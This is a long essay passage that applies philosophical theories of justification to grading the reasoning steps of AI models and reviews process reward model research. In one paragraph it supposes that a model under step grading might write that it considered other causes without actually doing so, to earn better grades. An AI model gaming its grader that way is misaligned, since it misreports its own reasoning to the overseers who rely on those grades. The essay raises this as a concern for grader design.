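A grader who follows Lyons would sort steps by what the model did, such as matching dates, comparing two versions or running a test. The grader would also record conditions that affect the model's performance broadly, such as the length of the log it had to read. The subject would matter only if it changed the method, so matching dates for a database and for a web server would count as the same type of process. This sorting may be wrong, because a trace shows the method the model wrote down, which may not be the one that produced the claim.

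Juan Comesaña's proposal is easier to apply to a written trace. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, describes the relevant process on this proposal as basing this belief on this evidence. A grader can find both the belief and the evidence in the trace. For step 4, the type would be "concluding that the upgrade is the cause from the fact that the failures began on the same day".

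Pairs this specific bring back the problem with necessary truths, because "concluding that 97 is prime because it isn't divisible by 2 or 5" is never wrong. A later version of Comesaña's proposal deals with this by requiring reliability for both the exact pair and broader pairs like it. If we widen the pair to all numbers below 100 that aren't divisible by 2 or 5, the success rate drops to 57.5%, as we saw earlier, and the step fails.

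Mark Wunderlich went further and gave up the search for a single type. Dutant and Olsson describe his view as assigning each process a list of reliabilities, one for each type it belongs to. A grader could report such a list for step 4, but would have to combine the numbers to pass or fail the step.

Statisticians often do this by adding imaginary cases to the narrow type, with the broad type's success rate. For example, the grader could use the 75% rate for debugging claims to add 20 imaginary timing claims, 15 of them right. The estimate for step 4 is then (22 + 15) / (40 + 20), or about 62%. If the grader had only four real timing claims, two of them right, the estimate would be 17/24, or about 71%, much closer to the broad rate. The choice of 20 is a judgment about how similar the two types are, but the grader can test it by checking which number best predicts the results of inferences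 left out of the calculation.

### The categories people already use

People usually explain a belief by saying that someone saw it, remembered it or guessed, not by describing algorithms or pairs. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, argues that this habit may largely solve the generality problem. He relies on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's finding that people prefer to name things at a middle level, saying "chair" more readily than "furniture" or "kitchen chair". In one of Rosch's studies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, at least 530 of 540 answers gave the same middle-level word for an object. Olsson predicted that people would agree in the same way about how someone formed a belief.

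Martin Jönsson tested the prediction by showing people clips of characters reaching conclusions and asking how the characters had reached them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that participants tended to choose the same verbs without being given any wording. The more reliable they thought a character's process was, the more likely they were to call the belief justified. These results count against Conee and Feldman's view that ordinary contexts don't single out any one type. But they don't show that the popular types are the right ones, since people could agree on a category that mixes good reasoning with bad.

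Olsson discusses a case where the verdict changes as the category narrows, much as it does for step 4. John sees Susan across a room, and seeing is reliable. Something partly blocks his view, and partly blocked seeing is unreliable. But it hides only her body, and seeing someone whose face is visible is reliable again. Olsson suggests starting with the narrowest category anyone has proposed, noting whether it is reliable, and then choosing the broadest category with the same verdict.

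Suppose step 4 falls under three categories: all inferences, causal claims in debugging, and causal claims from timing alone. The narrowest is unreliable at the 80% threshold, and the broadest unreliable category is causal claims in debugging. The step fails, and the verdict is based on 400 cases instead of 40. But if someone adds "this inference alone" to the list, the narrowest category is perfectly reliable, the broadest reliable category is all inferences, and the step passes. The rule is safe only if the grader has decided in advance how narrow a category may be.

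A team of graders could borrow the method of Jönsson's experiment. Several people would each use a few words to describe the reasoning move in a step, and the team would keep the labels they agreed on. This makes the sorting repeatable, which is useful in itself, but the team would still have to check whether error rates vary a lot among steps with the same label.

### Whether every standard has the problem

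Michael Bishop argued in 2010 that the generality problem is everybody's problem. As Lyons summarizes the argument, any theory of justification has to make sense of inferences of the form "I reached this belief by a reliable process, so it is true". Anyone who reasons like this has to say which process they mean. Conee replied in 2013 that the problem is specific to reliabilism and similar views. He argued that an evidentialist can point to the person's evidence to explain why such beliefs are justified, without first picking out the one process type that counts.

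Bishop's argument applies to graders whichever theory is right. A grader who passes a step because steps like it are usually right is making the inference Bishop describes, even if the grader is otherwise an evidentialist. Conee's reply can help a grader who looks only at how well the trace supports the claim. But Comesaña thinks the problem returns even then when we ask what the claim was based on, because evidentialists also have to choose one description of that basis over others.

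Goldman has a more relaxed answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a basketball player. Geraldine sinks more than 80% of her shots with roughly the same technique each time. Her friend Henry can tell that her technique is fairly reliable, although he couldn't describe it in detail. A grader can judge a model in the same way as long as the tasks stay similar. This is harder with an unfamiliar task, because the grader has to know which features of the earlier tasks the model's success depended on.

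### Where a process begins and when its record expires

Even after choosing a type of process, a grader has to decide where the process starts. Weatherson imagines traveling from Michigan to see a friend in New York. He may be very good at walking from the subway to his friend's apartment but bad at getting to the airport on time. His last step through the door completes both a reliable walk and an unreliable journey, and he sees no good way to say which one his arrival resulted from.

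In a trace, the local grade covers a single step and the prefix grade covers the whole sequence up to that step. Weatherson discusses a case in which every step is reliable but the whole is not. Suppose an agent reads a figure off a memory monitor, believes the figure, and concludes that the monitor was accurate on this occasion. The agent reads the figure correctly, the monitor is in fact a good one, and the last step is valid, so multiplying the local grades gives a high prefix grade. But the sequence is worthless as a way of checking monitors, because the agent would have reached the same conclusion about a broken one.

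For a reliabilist, the conclusion seems justified by the short process but unjustified by the long one. A grader can avoid the contradiction by separately grading any run of steps meant to check something, based on whether the check could have failed. Steps 2 and 3 of the data-job trace pass, since the agent could have found that the file had doubled in size.

The reliability of a process can also change over time. Frise gives the example of storm forecasting, which better instruments have made more accurate and which climate change could make less accurate again. Even after choosing "storm forecasting" as the type, we have to decide whether to count the whole record so far, a fixed period, or only the recent past, and Frise argues that every option has implausible results. For example, a type with 32 correct beliefs out of 40 just meets an 80% threshold. One more mistake lowers the rate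 to 32 out of 41, or 78%, and that single error makes the other beliefs of that type lose their justification. Tolly (2019), in *Does reliabilism have a temporality problem?*, replies that reliabilists have principled periods to choose from, and that the difficulty gives no new reason to reject their theory.

The difficulty is more pressing for AI systems, because developers can replace a model overnight. Suppose an agent's updated model gets 12 of its first 15 timing claims right. Adding these to the old record gives 34 of 55, or 62%, which may not describe either version. The new version's rate is 80%, but with only 15 cases the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 96%. The grader should keep separate records for each version and run a fixed set of problems with known answers after every update. It can still use the old record, with a small weight, to make up for missing cases. A grade given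 to an old trace should stay with the version that wrote the trace, since an update doesn't change the quality of earlier reasoning.

During training, the model changes with every update, so a type's track record can be out of date before it is large enough to use. The grades can also change which claims belong to a type. If causal claims based only on timing get low grades, the model may learn to add a sentence saying it considered other causes, without considering any. Its claims would then count as a type with a better record. They would eventually lower that type's reliability, but the grader would not detect the drop until it measured the type again.

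## Why a step's chance of leading to the right answer is a different measure

Building a track record for every type of inference takes many labeled cases, and developers who need grades for millions of steps usually want a method that requires less labeling. A common one is to cut a trace off after a given step, let a model finish it several times, and use the share of finished traces that reach the known answer as the step's success estimate. Like a reliability rate, this estimate is a percentage of correct results, but it measures what happens after the step, while reliabilism grades a step by the process that produced it.

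### Counting successful continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". A model they called the completer writes N continuations from the step, each ending in an answer. If K of the N answers match the key, the step can get either of two labels:

- Soft label: K/N.
- Hard label: 1 if K is at least 1, and 0 if K is 0.

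With N = 8, they labeled about 440,000 solutions to mathematics problems without human graders. They trained a process reward model on the hard labels and used its scores to train Mistral-7B, a small open model. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. Training it instead with a grader that scored only whole solutions raised its accuracy to 81.8% and 31.3%, respectively.

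K/N is a sample of an underlying probability, which Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, write as

P(the final answer is correct | the problem and all the steps so far).

This formula doesn't include the truth of the step's own conclusion or of its premises, although conditional reliability depends on both. The probability also depends on which model writes the continuations. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) object that a step's correctness shouldn't depend on which model continues from it.

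Eight continuations also give a rough estimate. If seven succeed, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 47% to nearly 100%. The hard label also depends on how many continuations we sample. A step from which the model succeeds 10% of the time has a 57% chance of a hard label of 1 with eight continuations, and a 99% chance with fifty. Li and colleagues deal with the noise by training a grader to predict both the success rate and how far to trust that prediction. Using these predictions to decide when to stop sampling answers reduced the generated text by up to a third and slightly improved accuracy.

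### A repaired slip and a difficult route

More sampling wouldn't help with these two invented cases. In the first, a model has to find the cost of seven tickets at $8 each plus a $10 fee, and it writes that 7 × 8 = 54. In seven of eight continuations, it checks the multiplication, changes 54 to 56 and correctly answers $66. In the eighth, it answers $64. The false step gets a soft label of 0.875 and a hard label of 1.

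In the second case, the model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. It writes that it can start from 1,000, subtract the numbers divisible by each of the four, add back those divisible by each pair, subtract those divisible by each set of three, and add back those divisible by all four. This method is correct, but it takes fifteen separate counts. Every continuation leaves one out or gets a sign wrong, so the step gets 0 on both labels.

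A reliabilist would ignore the continuations in both cases. If the model nearly always gets single-digit products right, its 54 may even be justified though false, like the traveler's belief about platform 4. That justification would come from the model's record at multiplication, not from the later repair. The counting rule passes if the model usually picks valid rules, even if it then carries them out badly.

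Both kinds of case are common enough to matter. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with human labels for the same steps, using seven models to write the continuations. The hard labels matched the human labels only 61% to 67% of the time, and the largest model's match rate wasn't the highest. They then had another model read each successful continuation and count it as a failure if it explicitly corrected the step. In the ticket case, this check would turn all seven successes into failures. Agreement rose to between 67% and 71%.

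This correction can't fix the counting rule, because a failed continuation doesn't show whether the earlier step was sound. For such cases, Xie and colleagues used the trained grader to revise labels that strongly conflicted with its predictions, then retrained it. Together, the two corrections raised its score on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first wrong step, from 30.4 to 57.4.

### The Qwen team's comparison

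In January 2025, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team published *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained 7-billion-parameter graders on three kinds of labels: the human grades in PRM800K, a larger model's direct judgments of each step, and success estimates from sampled continuations. The last two methods labeled the same 860,000 solutions, so their results can be compared directly. The human grades covered a smaller and different set of solutions.

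Each grader was tested in two ways. The first test was ProcessBench, scored by F1, which here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions that contain an error and accuracy on solutions that don't. In the second, a model wrote eight answers to each problem in seven sets of mathematics and science problems, and the grader picked the answer whose step scores had the highest product.

| Source of labels | Solutions | Error-finding F1 | Right answer picked from eight |
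|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The three graders' ranking at picking answers reverses when they are tested on finding errors. The differences in picking answers are small, and all three graders did worse than taking the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time. The differences in finding errors are much larger, especially on difficult problems. On the olympiad-level Omni-MATH problems, the grader trained on continuations found the first error in 12% of the flawed solutions and passed only 54% of the sound ones, while the grader trained on human labels found the first error in 30% and passed 86%. On grade-school problems, where a sound step usually leads to the right answer, the grader trained on continuations was the best of the three.

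The reversal happens because the test of picking one solution from eight scores only the final answer. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions with right answers and found flawed steps in many of them, more often on harder problems. A grader that notices those flaws marks the solutions down and may pick a wrong answer instead. A grader trained on success estimates tends not to mark them down, which doesn't hurt its score on this test. Among ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, a grader trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels found the error 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for one trained on the human labels. Several published graders also gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so the final answer largely decided how those solutions ranked, even though the graders were nominally trained to grade steps.

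A grader can multiply local grades to score a whole solution, but it shouldn't multiply success estimates, because each estimate already accounts for the steps still to come. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem and writes three routine steps that leave the chance unchanged, the product of the three estimates is 12.5%, but the chance is still 50%. Zhang and colleagues found that choosing answers by the last estimate worked better than choosing them by the product. Since their main comparison used products throughout, it probably understated how well the grader trained on continuations could pick answers.

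They then combined the two automatic methods in a "consensus filter", which kept a solution only if the model judge and the continuations put the first error in the same place. A competent judge would fail the 54 and pass the counting rule, so the filter would discard both traces. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained, and a grader trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter grader, trained on a larger filtered set, scored 73.5 at finding errors and picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, more often than the majority vote did.

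The filter keeps any mistake that the judge and the continuations share. It also removes steps that are sound but unlikely to lead to the right answer, or unsound but likely to, so the grader rarely learns from them. Even with the filter, direct judging by a stronger model did better on ProcessBench. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model, scored 87.9 when prompted to find the first error.

### Separate scores for correctness and success

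A grader can report both properties instead of discarding the disagreements. In *DuaShepherd*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained one grader on human labels and another on continuation labels, had both score the same solutions, and then trained a single model to produce both scores. On ProcessBench, the correctness score alone got 59.0, the success score alone got 27.2, and their product got 65.5. So the success score carries some information about errors, although it detects them poorly by itself.

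The product of the correctness and success scores helped less consistently in choosing among 64 answers. For Mistral-7B's answers, using it gave the right answer 52.6% of the time, about two points more than using either score alone. For DeepSeekMath's answers, the correctness score alone did slightly better than the product, and for Qwen2.5-Math's, the success score alone did equally well.

Wu and colleagues justify the product by the chain rule of probability, which says that

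P(steps correct and answer right) = P(steps correct) × P(answer right | steps correct).

But their success score estimates the chance of a right answer whether or not the steps so far are correct, so the product isn't exactly this probability. The product also doesn't show why a step scored badly. Suppose the 54 gets 0.05 for correctness and 0.875 for success, while the counting rule gets 0.95 and 0. Both products are close to zero, although the first step needs correcting and the second needs a better model to carry it out. Reporting the two scores separately keeps that information.

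*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) adds the scores instead. The idea comes from A*, a route-finding algorithm that adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance remaining. In the paper's tests, a correctness model was better at detecting errors early in a solution and a success model was better at detecting late ones, probably because a late error leaves little room for repair. The paper also tested beam search, in which a program extends only the few most promising partial solutions at each stage. On 500 competition problems, beam search was 3.8 percentage points more accurate with the combined score than with a correctness score alone.

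### Rewarding progress

A success estimate gives a step credit for the work of earlier steps. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% with one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. The second step has the higher success estimate, even though it made success less likely. Both steps would probably get a hard label of 1.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore reward the change:

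progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it.

A step's progress is the change it makes in the chance of reaching the right answer, measured with a separate model called the prover. The measured change is small if the prover is so strong that it almost always succeeds, or so weak that it almost never does. One way to get a prover is to give the original model K attempts and keep a right answer if there is one. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose a step raises p from 10% to 30%. With four attempts, the prover's chance rises from 34% to 76%, which makes the progress easier to see. With 64 attempts, it rises only from 99.9% to almost exactly 100%.

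Setlur and colleagues reject the usual assumption that step rewards should measure correctness. They argue that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer, and that a reward should encourage whatever helps. Searching with their progress scores was over 8% more accurate than ranking complete solutions with an outcome grader, and used between a fifth and two-thirds as much computation.

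Progress can also be a better guide to errors. Xiong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge that scored 53.8 on ProcessBench with hard labels and 61.9 with labels that took progress into account, though a smaller judge didn't benefit in the same way. But progress still differs from correctness. If the model was certain to solve the ticket problem before it wrote 54, that mistake lowers its chance of success by 12.5 percentage points. If it had a 50% chance on the counting problem, because it might have chosen an easier method, the sound counting rule lowers its chance by 50 points. Rewarding progress would penalize the sound step four times as heavily as the false one.

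### Trading one belief for later truths

Philosophers have argued about a similar way of judging beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* describes a family of theories that explain justification in terms of promoting something good, such as having true beliefs. In 1981 Roderick Firth described a case that seems to count against them, and Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, built a general objection on cases like it.

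In Berker's version, a set theorist needs six more months to finish a major proof, but his doctors expect an illness to kill him within two. He stubbornly believes that he will recover, and this belief significantly raises his chance of living long enough to finish the proof and derive many further results from it. Holding the belief is therefore a good way for him to gain true beliefs, but it hardly seems justified. Berker argues that theories which ground justification in promoting true belief must accept such trades, much as utilitarians accept harm to one person for the benefit of others. Since almost no epistemologist accepts all of these trades, he concludes that the whole approach is mistaken.

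A reasoning model can make the same trade. Suppose it writes, with no grounds, that a problem must have a short solution. The claim keeps it from giving up and raises its chance of success from 30% to 50%. A developer who rewards either success or progress will then reward an unjustified claim.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn (2014), in *A Defence of Epistemic Consequentialism*, reply that reliabilists don't accept the set theorist's trade. Reliabilists evaluate a process by how many truths it yields, but they evaluate a belief by the process that produced it. The theorist's belief came from clinging to hope against medical advice, which is not a reliable way to predict one's health.

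Berker had anticipated this reply. We can imagine a world where clinging to hope regularly leads people to many truths, so the process as a whole has good results. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn answer that only the beliefs a process directly produces count toward its reliability. They give an independent reason for this restriction. Seeing a book on a shelf may lead someone to read it and learn a great deal, but what they learn doesn't make their eyesight more reliable.

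The restriction doesn't remove every trade. Berker also imagines someone who, asked about any whole number, believes that it isn't prime. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, so nearly all the beliefs this habit directly produces are true. Yet it seems absurd that their truth could justify the belief that 7 isn't prime. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn accept that the belief is justified unless the person also has a defeater, which is information that removes the justification. An example is knowing that only 1 and 7 divide 7 and that this makes it prime.

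That is harder for a grader to accept. An agent looking for the one faulty change among 1,000 could dismiss every change without looking and be right 999 times. A grader can still fail these steps, because checking this way could never find the fault.

Berker and his critics agree, though, that later truths don't justify the set theorist's belief. A success estimate depends only on what comes after a step, so even a committed reliabilist has no reason to treat it as a measure of justification.

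### Search and certification

The success estimate is the right target for search. A developer deciding which partial solution to extend wants to know what will happen if this model continues from each one. The estimate should therefore depend on the model and account for any repairs it is likely to make. If the model can't build on a step, the developer should use the computation on another partial solution, even if the step is sound.

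The success estimate is the wrong target for certifying an argument, which means telling someone that they can rely on its steps. If someone later restored the old library version in the data-job example and confirmed that the upgrade was the cause, we could sample continuations from each step and count how many reached that answer. Perhaps six of eight would do so after step 2, the guess about the file, and seven after step 3, which rules the guess out. After step 4 names the upgrade, all eight probably would. Step 4 would then get a perfect label simply for stating the right answer, which amounts to outcome supervision. Step 5 would also get a perfect label, although the agent never tested its claim that the upgrade doubled memory use per row. The progress score for step 5 would be zero, the same as for a harmless repetition of step 4.

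In the original example, nobody could do this count in time, because the grade was due before anyone knew the cause. Faster versions of the method have the same limitation. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) replaces the continuations with a measure of how much a step shifts a model's probabilities toward the correct answer and away from wrong ones. This cut labeling time by 84% and generated text by 98%, but it still required the correct answer to each problem.

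A trained process reward model can score new traces without an answer key. But if it was trained on mathematics problems, its scores are predictions that nobody has tested on debugging traces. Counting how often the continuations agree can't replace an answer key either, because an agent that always blames the latest upgrade will produce continuations that agree even when the upgrade had nothing to do with the failure.

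## How internalism grades an inference

An internalist grades the claim that the upgrade caused the failures by looking at the information the agent had when it wrote the claim and judging whether that was enough to support it. This takes no success estimate or reliability rate, and the grader doesn't need to know the right answer, so the standard suits someone grading without an answer key. It is hard to say, though, what information a model has and how much is enough.

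### Fitting the evidence

Feldman and Conee's evidentialism holds that an attitude toward a claim is justified for a person at a time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at that time. The attitude can be belief, disbelief or suspended judgment. Someone looking at a green lawn in daylight should believe that something green is there, someone who has tasted sugar should disbelieve that it is sour, and everyone should suspend judgment about whether the number of ducks in existence is even. They add that if belief comes in degrees, stronger evidence calls for stronger belief. A grader can therefore compare the attitude a step expresses with the one the evidence supports, rather than only pass or fail the step.

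The principle covers only evidence the person has. Feldman and Conee discuss Hilary Kornblith's case of a conceited young physicist who gives a talk and is too absorbed in himself to hear a colleague's devastating objection. Kornblith thinks the physicist's belief in his theory is now unjustified, because he behaved irresponsibly. Feldman and Conee reply that he lacks integrity, but that this doesn't affect whether his belief is justified. If he really didn't hear the objection, he has the same evidence as before the talk, so his belief is as justified as it was then.

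An internalist grader who judges an inference by the evidence the agent has won't fail the agent merely for neglecting to open a file. But an agent that hasn't opened the file has less evidence, so it can justifiably claim less.

Feldman and Conee also define a stricter notion, well-foundedness, for attitudes that a person holds on the basis of good evidence. It requires that no larger body of the person's own evidence points the other way. Suppose the log in the data-job example also recorded memory failures in May. The agent couldn't then support step 4 by citing only the entries from June. So the grader has to consider everything the agent had read, not just the lines it cites. (Whether the agent actually used the evidence it cites is a separate matter.)

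### What a model has as evidence

According to Feldman and Conee, a person's evidence includes beliefs and sensory states such as feeling warm. What counts as a language model's evidence depends partly on the version of internalism. In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee (2001) distinguish accessibilism, on which justification depends only on what the person can reach by some special access, such as reflection, from mentalism, on which it depends on the person's mental life. They prefer mentalism and argue for it with pairs of cases. In one, a novice and an expert birdwatcher get the same good look at a woodpecker. Only the expert is justified in believing that it is a woodpecker, because only the expert knows what woodpeckers look like.

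Two language models could differ in the same way. Suppose they write the same trace, word for word, but only one learned in training how the upgraded library handles memory. If that learning counts as part of a model's mental life, a mentalist can say step 4 is justified for one model and not the other. A grader who sees only the trace has to give both the same grade.

The prompt and tool outputs are the closest thing a model has to perception, because they come from outside it, while its earlier steps are its own writing. *Position* (Lawrence and Maasch, 2025) draws this line in its definition of reasoning, where evidence comes from outside the reasoner and prior beliefs are the results of its own earlier steps. An earlier step can support a later one, but it can't pass on more support than it had, because otherwise an agent could turn a guess into evidence by writing it down.

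Knowledge a model gained in training is more like memory. Feldman and Conee admit that it is unclear whether something a person could recall only with prompting counts as part of their evidence. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, gives an example that favors counting it. If you know that your friend cancels bike rides when it rains, and you hear a forecast of rain, you can conclude that the ride is off without bringing your friend's habits to mind. Smithies thinks it is enough that you could bring them to mind on demand. A grader can test this in a model by asking what it relied on, though the answer may be a reason generated only afterwards.

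A mentalist might count some of the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text, as evidence, but a grader can't see them in the text. In practice, the grader is an accessibilist, who counts what is in the text plus any background knowledge that the model can state and the grader can confirm.

### Generated text that comes back as an observation

Agent software usually records a tool's output as an observation. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) describe what goes wrong when the tool is itself a language model. In one of their examples, an agent calls an "expert" tool to diagnose a patient. The tool passes the request to another model, which returns pneumonia as a hypothesis with a confidence of 0.65. The software records the reply as an observation, and the agent may then state the diagnosis outright, although nobody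 has examined the patient in the meantime.

They call this semantic laundering. A weakly supported claim gains standing by passing through a trusted interface, although nothing on the way added any support. In their view a step adds support only if it brings in a new observation or a new rule whose correctness someone has established independently. They therefore sort tools into three classes:

- Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report on the world.
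- Computations, such as sorting and filtering, transform observations by a fixed procedure.
- Generators, such as language models, produce claims, and software should never record these as observations.

A more capable generator doesn't solve the problem, because its output is still a guess, even if a better one. Romanchuk and Bondar argue, without experiments, that if software treats all tool results alike and lets them affect how firmly the agent may assert its claims, model-generated claims will end up being used to support other claims of the same kind.

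The data-job trace could easily contain such a case. If the agent had asked a "performance expert" tool about the upgrade, and the tool had returned the claim that the upgrade doubled memory use per row, step 5 would exactly match a tool result even though nobody had measured anything.

A complete ban on using generated text as evidence seems too strict, though. Feldman and Conee count testimony as evidence when the hearer has reason to trust the speaker, and an evidentialist can treat a generator the same way. When a diagnostic tool replies "pneumonia", the agent observes only the reply. That reply supports the claim that the patient has pneumonia only as far as the agent has reason to trust the tool, perhaps because it has seen how often the tool's diagnoses were right.

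Romanchuk and Bondar call their position anti-internalist, and a mislabeled tool shows how it differs from internalism. Suppose the software labels a reply as the output of a memory profiler when a language model wrote it. Feldman and Conee discuss Hilary, a man whose brain was recently put in a vat and who has a vivid but artificial memory of eating oatmeal yesterday. They hold that his belief about breakfast is false but well justified. By the same reasoning, the agent is justified in trusting the "profiler", and the fault lies with whoever labeled the tool. Someone deciding whether to act on the agent's claim still needs to know where the reply came from, so developers should record which tools are generators.

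### The link between premises and conclusion

Evidence doesn't support a conclusion it has nothing to do with. In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) mention someone who infers that they will pass a test because their horoscope promised great things. The premise about what the horoscope promised may well be true, but the person has no reason to think that horoscopes bear on tests.

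The philosopher Richard Fumerton turned this thought into a general requirement. To be justified in believing a conclusion on the basis of some evidence, a person must be justified in believing the evidence and in believing that it makes the conclusion probable.

Lewis Carroll published a famous difficulty for demands of this kind in 1895, in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts the premises of a simple geometrical argument but not its conclusion. Achilles asks it to accept also that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true. The tortoise agrees, adds this to the list of premises, and asks why it should now accept the conclusion. Achilles can only offer another premise of the same sort, and so on forever.

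The same thing could happen with step 3 of the data-job trace. The agent infers from a 5% rise in file size that the growth isn't the cause. A strict grader objects that the agent hasn't explained why a 5% rise is too small, so the agent adds, "If the file grew by only 5%, its growth is not the cause." The same grader can now object that the agent hasn't explained why those two statements together support the conclusion. Since each added statement leaves another link unstated, a grader who fails every step with an unstated link will fail every trace, however long.

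Fumerton can reply that he asks for a justified belief that the premises support the conclusion, not for another premise. But that belief needs justification too. As Smithies explains, if only inference can justify it, nobody can make one justified inference without having already made infinitely many. McHugh and Way think that beliefs about support do seem to come from inference. Someone who believes that fingerprints on the weapon point to the butler seems to be applying a general principle about fingerprints and weapons, and applying a principle to a case is an inference.

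Paul Boghossian's weaker requirement, the Taking Condition, says that inferring involves "the thinker taking his premises to support his conclusion" and drawing the conclusion because of that. In later work he treats this taking as an intuition, a way things strike the thinker, which can justify a belief without needing justification itself. Smithies replies that this leaves a regress much like Carroll's, because the thinker apparently needs another inference to get from "P supports Q" and "P" to "Q".

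Smithies also objects that the condition is too demanding. A toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" has worked out who is there, presumably without any concept of support. Boghossian himself describes quick, effortless adult inferences that seem to involve no taking state. He could deny that these are inferences, but then he would need another account of how the toddler knows.

Wright (2012) concludes that philosophers should drop the Taking Condition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, keep a modest version. They argue that when a rule built into a system's architecture guides it from one thought to another, the system implicitly takes the first to support the second. This account could apply to a language model, which can go from a matching date to a cause without writing anything about the link, if it has the kind of mental representations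 they have in mind.

A weaker requirement survives all these objections. Hlobil (2014), in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference*, points out that there is something paradoxical about drawing a conclusion while judging that the premises don't support it. McHugh and Way suggest that a purely negative condition might account for this: a person who infers a conclusion must not take the premises to be irrelevant to it. The positions ask quite different things of step 4:

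| Requirement | What step 4 would have to contain |
|---|---|
| Good support only | "The upgrade was on 2 June, when the failures began. The upgrade is the cause." |
| No denial of the link | The same, with nothing elsewhere in the trace such as "a matching date proves nothing" |
| Taking the premises to support the conclusion | The same, plus "the matching date points to the upgrade" |
| Justified belief in the link | All of this, plus a reason to believe it, such as "nothing else changed that day" |

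These philosophers disagree about what has to go on in a reasoner's mind, but in practice a grader can't check a link they can't see. So it makes sense to ask for Fumerton's kind of reason once, wherever the link isn't obvious, and then to judge that reason instead of asking for another one behind it.

A model should get no credit for merely asserting that the evidence "strongly supports" its conclusion, because the assertion can't repair a bad step. McHugh and Way locate the fault of an invalid inference in the inference itself, not in a mistaken belief about it.

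### Support that falls short of proof

Most steps in an investigation rest on support weaker than deductive validity, so they can be good steps and still have false conclusions. Inductive support makes a conclusion probable, as when an agent that has seen a job fail every night for a week expects it to fail tonight. Explanatory support is common in debugging and diagnosis, where the reasoner accepts a conclusion because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals.

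In an example from Feldman and Conee, Smith has excellent reasons to believe that his colleague Jones owns a Ford, but Jones is only pretending. Smith deduces from this false belief that someone in the office owns a Ford, which happens to be true because another colleague has one. Smith is justified in both beliefs until he learns of the pretense, and in neither afterward. A grader who failed the first step because it was false and passed the second because it was true would misjudge Smith's reasoning both before and after he learns of the pretense.

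Feldman and Conee say that justifying evidence makes a claim "epistemically probable". They admit that there may be no analysis of this kind of probability that ties it to truth as closely as one might hope. Still, ordinary probability theory shows what explanatory support depends on. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | this cause) / P(evidence | some other cause).

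Suppose the agent has reason to think that library upgrades cause 10% of failures like this one, so the odds that an upgrade caused it are 1 to 9. Suppose also that upgrades happen on one day in thirty. The dates are certain to match if the upgrade is the cause, and have a one in thirty chance of matching if the cause is unrelated. A match therefore raises the odds to 30 to 9, which makes the upgrade 77% likely to be the cause.

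Now suppose the company usually releases all its changes together. Some other change could easily have arrived on the same day as the upgrade. If the chance of a match under another cause is one half, the odds become only 2 to 9, and the upgrade is 18% likely to be the cause.

The dates and the wording of step 4 are the same in both versions, but the rival explanations account for the match better in one version than in the other, and the trace doesn't show this difference. An internalist uses the probabilities that fit the agent's evidence rather than the true ones. An agent that doesn't know how the company releases its changes should be correspondingly unsure about the cause, even though the upgrade is in fact to blame.

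### The criteria that AI researchers use

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* sorts the many criteria in use into four. Besides utility, which is a step's contribution to the right answer, there are:

- Groundedness: the step is true according to the question and any documents supplied with it.
- Validity: the step contains no errors. Some researchers require it to follow from earlier steps, others only that it not contradict them. In mathematics it usually means that the step is correct.
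- Coherence: earlier steps supply what this one needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing before it explains where the 42 came from.

The survey uses the false claim that Albert Einstein died in 1965 to distinguish groundedness from validity. The claim is ungrounded if the question gives the date as 1955. It is invalid if earlier steps give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76.

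An internalist can use groundedness to check that a step reports the model's evidence correctly. A step can be grounded in a document that is wrong, just as a belief can be justified by misleading evidence. Coherence corresponds roughly to the demand that reasons be available to a reader. It raises a version of Carroll's problem, because people disagree about how much a trace must spell out. In the survey's example, annotators marked the statement "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step in one dataset and as unnecessary in another. Utility has no place in an internalist grade. It can also differ widely from validity. Of the solutions that reached the right answer to olympiad-level problems, 51.8% contained an error.

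Validity fits everyday reasoning worst. If a valid step must follow from earlier steps, step 4 fails, as does nearly every other diagnosis. If it only has to be consistent with them, step 4 passes, but so would the claim that a power cut caused the failures. Neither test measures how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, which a grader of such steps most needs to know.

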